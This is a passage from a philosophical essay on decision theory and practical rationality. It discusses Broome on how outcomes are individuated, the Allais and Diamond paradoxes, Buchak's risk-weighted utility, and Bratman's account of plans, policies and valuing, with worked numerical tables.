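Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But if he has to choose between staying at home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering. Transitivity requires anyone with the first two preferences to prefer home to mountaineering, so Maurice appears to be irrational.

He has an explanation. Mountaineering frightens him, and sightseeing bores him. But it would be cowardly, he thinks, to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes that we had treated as one, and ranks four outcomes from best to worst:

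1. staying at home instead of going to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of mountaineering

This ranking contains no circle, and it accounts for all three of his preferences.

We often accept explanations of this kind. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, you choose the small one, because it would be greedy to take the big one and leave your friend the small one. Your choices form a circle if we list only the fruit, but nobody would call you irrational for avoiding greed.

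### If every difference counts

But the recruit can make a similar claim. She prefers full professor (A) to associate professor (B), B to assistant professor (C), and C to A. She can insist that a contract is a different outcome depending on which contract she turned down to get it.

| Choice | What she prefers | What she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A instead of B | B instead of A |
| B or C | B instead of C | C instead of B |
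| C or A | C instead of A | A instead of C |

Each of the six outcomes in the table appears only once. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons, so it does not apply to her preferences. Anyone can use this method, whatever their preferences and however many options they have, so if we always allow it, transitivity rules out no preferences.

The money pump does not solve the problem. The dean showed that the recruit would end up with her original contract and $60 less, but this assumes that the contract is the same outcome at the end as at the start. She could reply that she now has "A instead of B", an outcome she did not have before, and that she was glad to pay for it. This reply is silly, but to explain why, we have to say that the difference is not worth paying for, and a Humean has agreed not to judge what is worth wanting.

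The rule about means and ends is just as easy to evade. Suppose a woman takes the slower and more expensive of two trains to the same town, and says she wants only to arrive early and save money. We can accuse her of choosing bad means to her ends. But if she adds that she prefers the slow train for its own sake, the rule no longer applies, because it covers only people who have no preference between the acts themselves.

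A Humean could respond by giving up transitivity. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases. But a moderate Humean who responded this way would have to say which cases those are, and would be giving up the most widely accepted of her rules.

### Requirements of indifference

Broome suggests two ways to give transitivity some force. One is to restrict which outcomes count as different. He calls a difference between two outcomes a justifier if it could justify preferring one to the other. On his principle of individuation by justifiers, outcomes count as different exactly when they differ by a justifier. If cowardice is a justifier, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and his preferences don't violate transitivity. If it isn't, they are the same outcome, and his preferences are circular.

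The other way is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't matter. Broome calls this a rational requirement of indifference. Suppose such a requirement means Maurice must be indifferent between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering. He prefers the first to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the second. By transitivity he must prefer the first to the second, which the requirement forbids.

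The two methods reach the same verdicts, so Broome does not need to choose between them. He argues that we must decide whether it matters if Maurice shirked a challenge before we can say whether his preferences are transitive, but he doesn't need to settle whether Maurice is right about cowardice. Two people who agree about logic may still disagree about whether his preferences are transitive, because only one of them thinks shirking a challenge matters.

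A Humean cannot accept either method. Under a requirement of indifference, it is irrational to prefer one particular thing to another, whatever else a person prefers, and the Humean's basic claim is that no preference is irrational in that way. Applying the principle of individuation takes the same kind of judgment, because we have to decide whether a difference makes a preference rational. Both judgments are substantive, since they concern what it makes sense to care about.

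A requirement of indifference could also make Otto's preferences inconsistent in the ordinary formal sense. Suppose the day of the week is not a justifier, so Otto must be indifferent between an hour of agony on Tuesday and an hour of agony on Wednesday. He prefers a twinge on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. Transitivity then requires him to prefer the twinge on Wednesday to the agony on Tuesday, but he prefers the agony.

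Broome's argument shows only that, for transitivity to have any force, it must be irrational to care about some differences. Street could accept this but deny that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is one of them. She would no longer be a Humean in Broome's sense, but she could keep her verdict on Otto. Someone could likewise accept a few requirements of indifference, enough to judge the recruit irrational but not the stamp collector.

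### Preferences that no choice could reveal

The Humean has a natural way to limit redescription without judging what anyone ought to care about. She can say that two outcomes are different whenever the person has a preference between them. If Maurice doesn't care which alternative he turned down, then staying at home is a single outcome for him, and his preferences are irrational by his own standards. If he does care, there are four outcomes, and he ranks them consistently.

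Four outcomes make six pairs, however, and Maurice could face a choice between the members of only three of them.

| Pair | Could Maurice face this choice? | What he must prefer to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Home instead of Rome, or Rome | Yes | His actual preference, home |
| Rome, or mountaineering | Yes | His actual preference, Rome |
| Mountaineering, or home instead of mountaineering | Yes | His actual preference, mountaineering |
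| Home instead of Rome, or mountaineering | No | Home instead of Rome |
| Rome, or home instead of mountaineering | No | Rome |
| Home instead of Rome, or home instead of mountaineering | No | Home instead of Rome |

The fourth pair, for example, is impossible because if mountaineering is on offer and Maurice stays at home, he has stayed at home instead of mountaineering. Broome calls preferences about pairs like this non-practical. Transitivity now determines what Maurice should prefer in the last three rows but does not restrict his preferences in the first three. In general, a person can have any practical preferences she likes, provided that her non-practical preferences fit them. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences, which makes her view no stricter about choices than the extreme one.

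A non-practical preference is also hard to define. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts the economists' definition of a preference as a disposition to choose. Nobody could offer Maurice a choice between his two ways of staying at home, so this definition does not give him a preference between them. Letting him pick whether he is invited to Rome or to the mountains may not solve this, because if he picked Rome and then stayed at home, he would know that he had passed up the mountains and might still feel like a coward.

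A Humean could instead treat a preference as a comparative desire, which Maurice can have even if he can never act on it. Maurice would then need a way to find out which outcome he desires more. Broome thinks the natural way is to ask which would be better, for example by considering whether staying at home would be cowardly and how much that would matter. If Maurice has to settle the question like this, his preference depends on a judgment about value, and such judgments can be mistaken. Broome returned to the subject in "Reasoning with Preferences?" (2006). According to his summary in a list of his publications (2023), he found it hard to distinguish reasoning with preferences from reasoning with beliefs about what is better, and he reached no clear conclusion.

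James Dreier, who wanted decision theory to be the core of a Humean account of rationality, defends the moderate view in his 1996 essay. He thinks Broome's requirements are too strict, because Maurice may rationally care about things that other people think trivial. Dreier would only ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how the two compare with each other. Maurice is irrational if he had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the relation between the options, but he is not irrational if, in a choice he can only imagine, he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering.

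Mamou objects that this preference is neither necessary nor sufficient. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She likes Rome more than skiing and skiing more than staying at home, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. When she stays at home, she doesn't care which alternative she turned down, and she would always rather ski than stay at home. She therefore fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou's Alanis is just like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go skiing. She passes the test, but the preference that lets her pass has nothing to do with the homesickness that explains her choices.

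These cases count against a test that uses the same pair of outcomes for everyone. Dreier can easily adapt the test by asking about whichever outcome a person's own explanation divides in two. On this version, Mauricette should say that going to Rome instead of skiing is better than going to Rome instead of staying at home, and she does. Mamou replies that people would then have to examine a great many imaginary choices before anyone could call them rational, which is an odd burden to put on them. But we usually ask for an explanation only when someone's choices look inconsistent, and Maurice already had one.

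Dreier's defence seems to me to succeed against part of Broome's argument.

It preserves the kind of criticism Savage made of himself, in which a person finds, on reflection, that he does not care about the difference his choices depended on. But it works only for Humeans who trust people's reports about choices they will never face and who think a preference is more than a disposition to choose, so economists who define preference by choice cannot use it.

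Philip Pettit (1991) suggested a further source of evidence. He argued that people want outcomes because of their properties. For example, John may want to go to the cinema because he will enjoy the film, but also not want to go because it will disappoint his mother. Decision theory starts from attitudes to whole outcomes, so Pettit concluded that it depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same. Mamou finds this reliance poorly supported, but everyday psychology could help the Humean. If Maurice also makes himself jump off high diving boards and argue with his boss, he probably does mind being a coward, and we can infer that he would rather stay at home when mountaineering isn't an option.

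The inference assumes that Maurice minds cowardice in much the same way wherever it occurs. Someone who minded it only at home, or only on Tuesdays, could fit the same evidence. We rightly ignore these possibilities when we interpret people, but Broome could say we ignore them because such distinctions would make no sense.

Mamou holds that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent. Savage made this assumption too. If you care whether an Italian restaurant serves tiramisu, your description of the choice must mention it. On this view, the theory doesn't determine whether a description is legitimate, and a moderate Humean can leave that to a separate theory of how people represent their choices. This protects the axioms, but it leaves no grounds for criticizing the recruit until that separate theory exists. If that theory depends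 only on what she cares about, it will face the same difficulty over preferences she could never act on.

### The Allais choices

Broome's argument also applies to independence, the axiom at stake in Allais's choices. In Option 1, all 100 tickets pay $1 million, so the prize is certain. In Option 2, 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Options 3 and 4 are the same as Options 1 and 2 respectively, except that those 89 tickets pay nothing.

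Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A person who prefers option 1 to option 2 must have

0.11u(1) + 0.89u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1).

If she also prefers option 4 to option 3, she must have

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Independence allows us to cancel the last term on both sides of each line, and the two lines then contradict each other.

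People often defend these preferences by appealing to regret at having turned down a certain million. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, explain why there is less to regret under option 4. Someone who wins nothing there would almost certainly have won nothing anyway, since 89 of the 90 losing tickets also lose under option 3. If we give "nothing, after turning down a certain million" its own utility, r, the first line becomes

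0.11u(1) > 0.01r + 0.10u(5),

which no longer conflicts with the second.

The regret may have to be severe. Suppose u(0) is 0, u(1) is 1 and u(5) is 2. Then r must be below −9, so regret must make winning nothing worse by more than nine times the value of a million dollars. If u(5) is only 1.2, r only has to be below −1.

It also matters what she regrets. Suppose her regret comes from learning that the other option would have paid a million. If she sees the ticket, she will feel it when ticket 1 comes up under option 4 as well as under option 2. The same r then appears in both lines, and the conflict returns. To escape it, she has to say that giving up a certainty is worse than giving up a good chance.

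Broome's principle makes this defence depend on whether it is rational to care about having given up a certainty. If it is, the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes, and the preferences don't violate independence. If it isn't, they are the same outcome and the preferences are irrational. Either way, the example does not refute independence. Broome finds the axiom plausible because only one ticket will be drawn, and it is hard to see how the prize on an undrawn ticket could affect the value of the prize that someone wins. If it does, perhaps by causing regret, that effect belongs in the description of what she wins.

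Lara Buchak rejects this treatment of the case in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her view, someone may prefer option 1 without expecting regret or thinking that one way of winning nothing is worse than another. That person may care about how the possible results are spread, which is a feature of the whole gamble and not of any single outcome. Buchak therefore keeps the outcomes as they are and changes how we combine their utilities. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the chance.

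With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 again, the results are:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

This person prefers option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3 without needing a regret of −9. If we used the chance itself instead of its square, we would get ordinary expected utility. Buchak argues that rationality leaves people some freedom in choosing the function, as it does in choosing utilities.

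Defenders of expected utility can answer, as the philosopher Paul Weirich has proposed, that the risk a person took is part of what happens to her. But someone who says she dislikes the spread of possible outcomes and feels no worse about losing after a gamble seems to be describing a real attitude, and Buchak's theory represents it more directly. Her theory still faces Broome's larger problem, because it requires preferences to be transitive, so anyone who uses it must decide whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same.

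### Who gets the kidney?

The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar difficulty about fairness in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to treatment. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. If u(Ann) and u(Bob) are the utilities of each patient's getting it, this preference requires

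0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob) > u(Ann) and 0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob) > u(Bob).

Both cannot be true, because an average is never greater than both of the numbers that go into it.

Broome would again distinguish more outcomes. Bob's getting the kidney after a fair toss differs from his getting it because a doctor picked him. If the first has a utility of 10 and the second 8, and the same is true for Ann, the toss has an expected utility of 10 and giving the kidney directly to either patient has an expected utility of 8. The preference for the toss now maximizes expected utility.

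Someone who insists on tossing a coin to decide which of two identical tins of soup to open has a preference with the same structure. We could make it consistent in the same way, by distinguishing soup chosen by a coin from soup chosen by hand, but unless he enjoys tossing coins, it is hard to see why he should care about the difference. Broome can treat the two cases differently because he has an account of why the toss matters to Ann and Bob. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a kidney that the hospital can't divide, but a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance of it.

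Bradley and Stefánsson think that relabelling outcomes as fair or regretted is unsatisfactory as decision theory, because it adds new outcomes without explaining how they arise from the options and treats Allais's case and Diamond's as unrelated. They think people in both cases care about what would have happened. They therefore extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory to include propositions about what would have happened. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

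In their version, the proposition "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" can be more desirable than "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, and he would have got it on tails too". The first describes a lottery and the second favouritism, so the theory doesn't need a separate label for fairness. They treat regret the same way, by comparing two kinds of loss, one where the safe choice would have paid and one where it might not have.

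Bradley and Stefánsson also prove that, in their framework, expected utility theory depends on both separability, which is roughly the independence axiom, and the separate assumption that only what actually happens matters. Neither implies the other, though philosophers and economists had often thought that the second led to the first. In their general formulation, expected utility theory also requires beliefs about what would happen under one supposition to be independent of beliefs about what would happen under another. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and you learn that you would win it if you opened the box on the right. You can infer that you would win nothing if you opened the one on the left. Your beliefs are then not independent, but you are not irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require people to maximize expected utility.

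A follower of Savage could reply that the location of the prize is a state of the world and opening a box is an act, so the theory never requires the two beliefs to be independent. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that one can restrict the theory in a way like this. But they answer that a theory restricted to cases where what might have been makes no difference would not apply to the choices Allais and Diamond described.

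Their theory still has content, because preferences among all these propositions must satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. One axiom rules out ranking "Ann or Bob gets the kidney" above every way it could come true. But the theory allows people to care about what might have been in any consistent way. The man with the soup tins can say that a tin he opens after heads is better if he would have opened the other after tails, and his preferences will satisfy the axioms just as Diamond's do.

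## Bratman on plans, and on policies that settle what we value

Broome argues that we must judge which differences between outcomes matter before we can say whether someone's preferences are consistent. Few of us have time to think that through every time we act, so we decide some things in advance and rely on those decisions later. Michael Bratman built a theory of rational agency on this fact. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of plans. His later work adds that some plans are about how to deliberate, including how much weight to give family, work or pleasure. Decision theory takes such weights as given, so Bratman's account bears on where a utility function comes from.

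### Plans that leave most things open

Bratman rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that to intend something is just to have certain desires and beliefs, because intentions have to meet a standard that desires don't. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today. He can have both desires without being irrational, even if he knows there isn't time for both. But if he intended to do both while knowing this, he would be irrational.

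Suppose Ruth would like to visit a friend in Edinburgh this weekend and would like just as much to go walking in Wales. She decides on Edinburgh. Her desires may still be evenly matched, but she now has a plan, and it changes how she thinks and acts.

On Friday evening Ruth will go to the station unless something stops her or she changes her mind. Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling" for this reason, whereas a desire is only one possible influence on what a person does. She stops comparing Edinburgh with Wales each morning and has new problems to solve, such as which train to catch and where to sleep. When a neighbour invites her to dinner on Saturday, she can decline without working out how much she would enjoy it, because dinner doesn't fit the plan. In Bratman's terms, the plan is a filter of admissibility on her options.

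Her plan is partial, since she has settled where to go but not what to do there. She couldn't plan every step in advance, and trying would waste effort, because she will know more about the weather and her friend's mood once she arrives.

An agent with unlimited time and information could compare every option afresh at every moment. Ruth can't, and her filter rules out the dinner, which might have been the best evening of her year. But it also lets her buy a cheap ticket and lets her friend buy food for two. Bratman describes the ability to settle on plans as a kind of universal means, because it helps people pursue very different goals. It would also help Otto plan his week around an agonizing appointment on Tuesday.

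### Consistency, means and stability

Plans can do this only if they meet certain standards, one of which is consistency. Ruth's intentions should fit together into a single plan that she could carry out if her beliefs were true. She knows she can't get from Edinburgh to Bristol in an hour, so she would fail this standard if she intended to be in Edinburgh at six and in Bristol at seven, even though the two intentions don't contradict each other.

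Consistency does not require an agent to believe that she will do what she intends. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home, although he knows that he often goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so his intention is consistent with his beliefs.

Another standard is means-end coherence. Someone who intends to go to medical school but doesn't intend to take the entrance exam fails to meet it. The standard requires you to intend only those means that you think won't come about unless you intend them. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, cites an example of Broome's in which you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and need to wake at six. Your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every day, so you don't have to intend to wake then.

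Bratman's argument for both standards is pragmatic. We form intentions about the future largely to coordinate what we do at different times and with other people. Someone whose plans conflict, or who never adopts the means to carry them out, will often fail to coordinate, whatever she is trying to achieve.

The third standard is stability, which is harder to state because people should sometimes change their plans. Bratman proposes judging a person's habits of reconsidering by how well they serve her ends, and judging a particular refusal to reconsider by whether it comes from a good habit. Since reconsidering takes time and disrupts other plans, he expects people with good habits to usually leave a plan alone unless something important has changed.

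This covers Ruth as long as she doesn't think about Wales again. But people do reconsider, often when tempted. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who likes wine with dinner and also likes to work afterwards. A second glass ruins the work, so she adopts a policy of drinking only one. During dinner, she would rather have a second glass, just this once, though she still thinks one glass a night is better than two. Can it be rational for her to refuse?

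On the usual view, it can't, because a rational person does what she now ranks highest, and she now ranks the second glass highest. Bratman agrees that this is normally right. A policy has some presumption in its favour, but keeping to it whenever one preferred something else would be what he calls policy worship. He thinks the wine is an exception because the drinker knows that she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. People who plan usually care about how they will see things afterwards, so this knowledge can undermine her present ranking.

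The appeal to regret also explains when to abandon a policy. If a friend she hasn't seen for ten years turns up with a good bottle, she may know that she won't regret losing an evening's work. Bratman's argument then gives her no reason to refuse a drink.

These arguments show why it is useful to be someone who makes plans and usually sticks to them. They don't show that a person has a reason to be consistent on an occasion when inconsistency would do no harm. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman accepts that the argument from practical benefits needs supplementing and adds one from self-governance, which means guiding one's thought and action from a standpoint of one's own.

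### Two targets and one prize

Bratman himself devised a case that seems to count against the consistency norm. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each she has to guide a missile into a target. She gets a prize for hitting either target. But the games are linked, and if she is about to hit both targets at once, both machines shut down and she gets nothing. She knows all this, and that each target is hard to hit.

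Suppose that she has a 0.3 chance of hitting any target she aims at, that neither attempt affects the other, and that both missiles would arrive together.

| What she does | Chance of hitting target 1 | Chance of hitting target 2 | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only at target 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Aims only at target 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Aims at both | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The 0.21 is the chance that one missile is on course and the other is not, 0.3 × 0.7. Aiming at both is clearly sensible, although there is a 0.09 chance of shutting down the machines. (If she were a better shot, with a chance above 0.5 for each target, she would do better to pick one.)

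If she intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, she has two intentions that she knows she can't carry out together. She then violates the consistency norm, even though she is playing well.

Bratman keeps the norm and denies that she intends to hit either target, though she is trying to hit each one and may intend to try. If she does hit target 1, she hits it intentionally, since she wanted to hit it and watched it as she steered. Bratman concludes that what he calls the Simple View, on which anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it, is false.

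Other philosophers think that trying to do something involves intending to do it, or that to intend something is to have it as a settled goal. For them, the player has both intentions and is rational, so the norm must be wrong. Núñez offers them a weaker norm, which is roughly that if you intend one thing and believe that intending a second would prevent the first, you must not intend the second.

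This norm allows the player to intend to hit both targets. She believes that hitting target 1 would stop her from hitting target 2, but she doesn't believe that intending to hit target 1 would, because she will probably miss. If she were sure to hit target 1 if she tried, the norm would forbid intending to hit both. This seems right, since she would be sabotaging her own attempt on target 2. Núñez models the change on the donkey example, where it also matters whether you need to intend something, not just whether it needs to happen. He claims only that critics of the stronger norm have no reason to reject his norm, not that his norm is correct.

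Duijf, Broersen and Meyer (2018), in *Conflicting intentions*, revise the norm differently. They accept Bratman's view that intentions have to guide action, and ask directly whether a person's intentions can all guide her at once. Their norm of practical consistency requires that at least one available action be optimal for every intention she has. If some actions would guarantee that she fulfils an intention, only those are optimal for it. If none would, any action that might fulfil it is optimal.

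In one of their examples, Britney can enter a gamble that is certain to win her either a doughnut or a cookie, but not both. If she doesn't gamble, she gets nothing. She intends to get the doughnut and also intends to get the cookie. These intentions are inconsistent, but they cause her no trouble, because she has to gamble to fulfil either one.

Ann has the opposite problem. Her one dollar will buy broccoli or cauliflower but not both, and the shopkeeper offers to let her gamble it for a chance to win both. She intends to get broccoli, to get cauliflower, and to get both.

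| What she does | Broccoli | Cauliflower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys broccoli | certain | impossible | impossible |
| Buys cauliflower | impossible | certain | impossible |
| Gambles | possible | possible | possible |

Ann's intentions are consistent, since she would achieve all three if she won the gamble. But she must buy broccoli to be sure of getting it, buy cauliflower to be sure of getting that, and gamble to have any chance of getting both. Whatever she does, she acts against one of her intentions.

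Duijf and colleagues prove that their norm and the ordinary one agree whenever a person's intentions are individually achievable and concern only her own actions. The two norms differ only when success depends partly on luck or on other people. Bratman's account of shared activity includes intentions that *we* do something together, and he applies the same norm to them, so he can't avoid the problem by limiting his norm to a person's own actions.

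Practical consistency permits the video game player to intend to hit both targets, because aiming at both might hit either one. But this result depends on treating every possible success alike, however unlikely. Duijf and colleagues note that we could instead call an action optimal for an intention when it has the highest expected utility with respect to that intention. In the first table, the best way to hit target 1 is to aim only at target 1, which gives her a chance of 0.30 instead of 0.21, and the best way to hit target 2 is to aim only at target 2. No action is best for both, so although she is playing as she should, her intentions are no longer practically consistent.

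This result favours Bratman's description of the case. Someone whose settled aim was to hit target 1 would not reduce her chances of hitting it by aiming at target 2 as well. The player aims at both because she wants the prize and doesn't care which target she hits to win it.

### Valuing as a policy

Ruth's plan for the weekend settles what to do. A policy, such as having one glass of wine at dinner, settles what to do on every occasion of a certain kind. A person can also have policies about how to decide, and Bratman uses these to explain valuing. In *Valuing and the Will* (2000) and the essays collected as *Structures of Agency* (2007), he argues that to value something, in the basic case, is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the deliberation that moves you to act.

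Valuing something in this sense differs from judging it to be good. Ruth may think chess, gardening and Persian poetry are all worth a great deal of anyone's time, but only gardening affects how she spends her Saturdays. She isn't making a mistake by leaving out the other two, because there are more good things than anyone has time for. Bratman doesn't think recognizing a good puts a person under any rational pressure to pursue it.

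Bratman appeals to policies partly because of a difficulty with an earlier theory. Harry Frankfurt had suggested that what a person really wants depends on her desires about her own desires. A man may long for revenge but wish that the longing did not move him, and on Frankfurt's view this wish can show what he really wants. Gary Watson objected that the wish is only one more desire, and that adding it to the conflict does not explain why the man should be identified with one desire rather than another.

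Bratman answers that policies connect a person's life over time in a way that desires need not. When Ruth plans on Monday to travel on Friday, she expects to act on Friday because of Monday's plan, and on Friday she takes herself to be carrying it out. Philosophers in John Locke's tradition think such psychological connections help make someone the same person over time. Bratman infers that a policy about what to count as a reason has a strong claim to express where the person herself stands. The wine drinker's preference for a second glass "just this once" has a weaker claim, because it guides only one decision.

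Suppose the man adopts a policy of not treating his desire for revenge as a reason. Bratman thinks the policy also excludes reasoning that begins "revenge is justified" and never mentions the desire. A reviewer of *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that this reasoning relies on a different consideration, so it isn't clear why the policy covers it. The man could avoid the problem by adopting a policy of giving no weight to revenge itself.

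### Family and career

Policies of this kind matter most when a person's reasons don't settle how to balance the things she cares about. Bratman often uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young Frenchman must choose during the war between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. He thinks both courses have great value and can't say that either has more. If he decides to give more weight to the fight, he need not think someone else who stayed at home would be mistaken.

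A less dramatic case shows how a policy could determine a utility function. Ana, a nurse, can stay in her present job, run a ward in another city, or take a post abroad that would keep her away from her family. Suppose we can score each option from 0 to 10 for family life and for her career, and add up the scores after weighting them. (Bratman's account does not need numbers, and real choices rarely supply them.)

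| Option | Family | Career | Total if family gets 0.4 of the weight | Total if family gets 0.6 | Total if family gets 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Run the ward | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Go abroad | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Ana thinks hard about her reasons and concludes that family should get between 0.4 and 0.7 of the weight. She can't narrow the range further. This rules out going abroad, which isn't the best option at any weight in the range. But it doesn't decide between the other two, because staying is better if family gets more than half the weight and running the ward is better if it gets less. A slightly better offer from the ward wouldn't help. If the career score rose from 9 to 9.5, the break-even weight would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.52, which is still within her range.

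Ana's preferences have the same kind of gap as in the Fabergé egg and wedding album example, so no single utility function represents her view. She adopts a policy of giving family 0.6 of the weight. Staying now ranks highest, and she will also follow the policy when a conference clashes with a school play.

Without a policy, she might give family 0.4 of the weight in the spring and 0.7 in the autumn. She would move to run the ward and then move back. Her reasons would have permitted each decision, but she would end up where she started, having paid for two moves.

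In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses a similar change of mind. Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother and later leaves to fight. He acts on something he values each time, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less fully over time than if he had kept to his first decision. There may still be some continuity if, for instance, both decisions belong to a lasting, higher-level plan to honour his loyalties. And changing course needn't count against someone who has learned something new. If Ana discovered that the ward was about to close, keeping her plan to run it would just be stubborn.

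### Are the weights justified, or only hers?

Before Ana adopted her policy, she had no more reason to give family 0.6 of the weight than 0.5. If adopting the policy made 0.6 the correct weight, she could create reasons just by making up her mind. Bratman wants to avoid this sort of bootstrapping. When he defends sticking to the one-glass policy, he says that the earlier decision puts a burden of proof on any challenge to it, but he denies that the decision is a further reason to weigh against the wine. We can treat Ana's policy in the same way. She can rely on it when she deliberates and needn't reopen the question without cause, but someone who settled on 0.5 would be just as justified.

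A policy can also fall outside the range that Ana's reasons allow. Suppose she instead gave family only 0.1 of the weight. Going abroad would then score 9.0, running the ward 8.4 and staying 4.4, so by her own policy she should go abroad. Bratman would call that choice instrumentally rational, meaning rational relative to what she now values and plans. He allows that we may also criticize what a person values for failing to track important goods, but that criticism goes beyond instrumental rationality, and his theory of valuing does not supply the standard it requires.

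Otto could have a policy of giving no weight to pain on future Tuesdays, and he might have followed it for years and arranged his calendar around it. The policy would then connect his life over time as well as anyone's policy does, and we would have as much reason to say that it shows where he stands. This would make his indifference fully his own, but it wouldn't give Parfit's supporters any reason to think better of it.

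A person's policy can even conflict with her own judgment of what is good. The review of *Structures of Agency* describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children together matters more than her own child's, but whose policy is to give her own child's welfare more weight. The reviewer can see how valuing may go beyond a person's beliefs about what is good, but asks why it is not irrational when it conflicts with them.

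One answer is that she may also believe that parents are entitled to favour their children, which would make her policy compatible with her judgments as a whole. If she instead believes that she ought to give the other children more weight, the reviewer's objection is much stronger. Either way, we have to defend the policy by appealing to what she has reason to do, since no one disputes that she has adopted it.

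In *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* (2014), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith argue that an account of autonomous action should ask whether a person has reason to hold her desires and beliefs and to act on them, not whether they are her own. They also object that the view on which a desire becomes a person's own when she endorses it at a higher level should extend to beliefs but does not.

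Bratman can resist part of this. Ana's reasons left a range of weights open, so asking which weights she had reason to adopt would not have told her which job to take. It seems important that the choice within that range was hers. But his account relies on some other way of finding the limits of the range, and the disputes over Otto and the coherent anorexic are about those limits.

### Taking a high estimate for granted

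Ana can't decide to be 0.6 confident that it will rain in the way she can decide to give her family 0.6 of the weight. Her confidence should follow the evidence, whatever would be convenient. Bratman argues in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992) that people can nevertheless decide what to take for granted when making a particular plan. He calls this acceptance in a context, and distinguishes it from belief.

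Bratman's example is a person planning a building project who must work out whether there is enough money to do it all at once. The planner has only rough estimates of each item's cost, so he assumes that each will cost the most it plausibly could. With invented figures, the estimates might be as follows.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Timber | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Roofing | $15,000 | $25,000 |
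| Labour | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $110,000 |

He has $100,000. He takes for granted the high estimates, which total $110,000, and so decides to build in two stages. But he doesn't believe the project will cost that much. If a friend offered a prize for the closest guess at the final bill, he would name a lower figure, perhaps $92,500. He has the same evidence in both cases, but a mistake in planning the build would be worse, because running out of money halfway through would leave him with a house without a roof.

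Expected utility can explain why his assumption is sensible. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the bill will exceed $100,000, that running out of money would cost him an extra $40,000, and that building in stages costs an extra $5,000. If he cares only about expected cost, he should build in stages, because the expected loss from running out of money is 0.2 × $40,000, or $8,000, which is more than $5,000. He reaches the same decision by taking the high estimates for granted, without working out the odds. If the chance were only 0.1, the expected loss would be $4,000, and the shortcut would make him too cautious.

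People can also believe something without taking it for granted. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* (Belkoniene and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2019) adapts a case in which Sarah's nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich. She can tell which sandwich is tuna, but her credence that he dislikes tuna is 0.55. She believes the sandwich on the right is almond butter, which she thinks he likes. But it looks just like the peanut butter one, and she is only 0.8 confident that she remembers where she put them.

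Suppose the utility is 1 for a sandwich he likes, 0 for one he dislikes, and −100 for an allergic reaction.

| What Sarah gives him | Expected utility if she takes it for granted that the right-hand sandwich is safe | Expected utility if she allows a 0.2 chance of peanuts |
|---|---|---|
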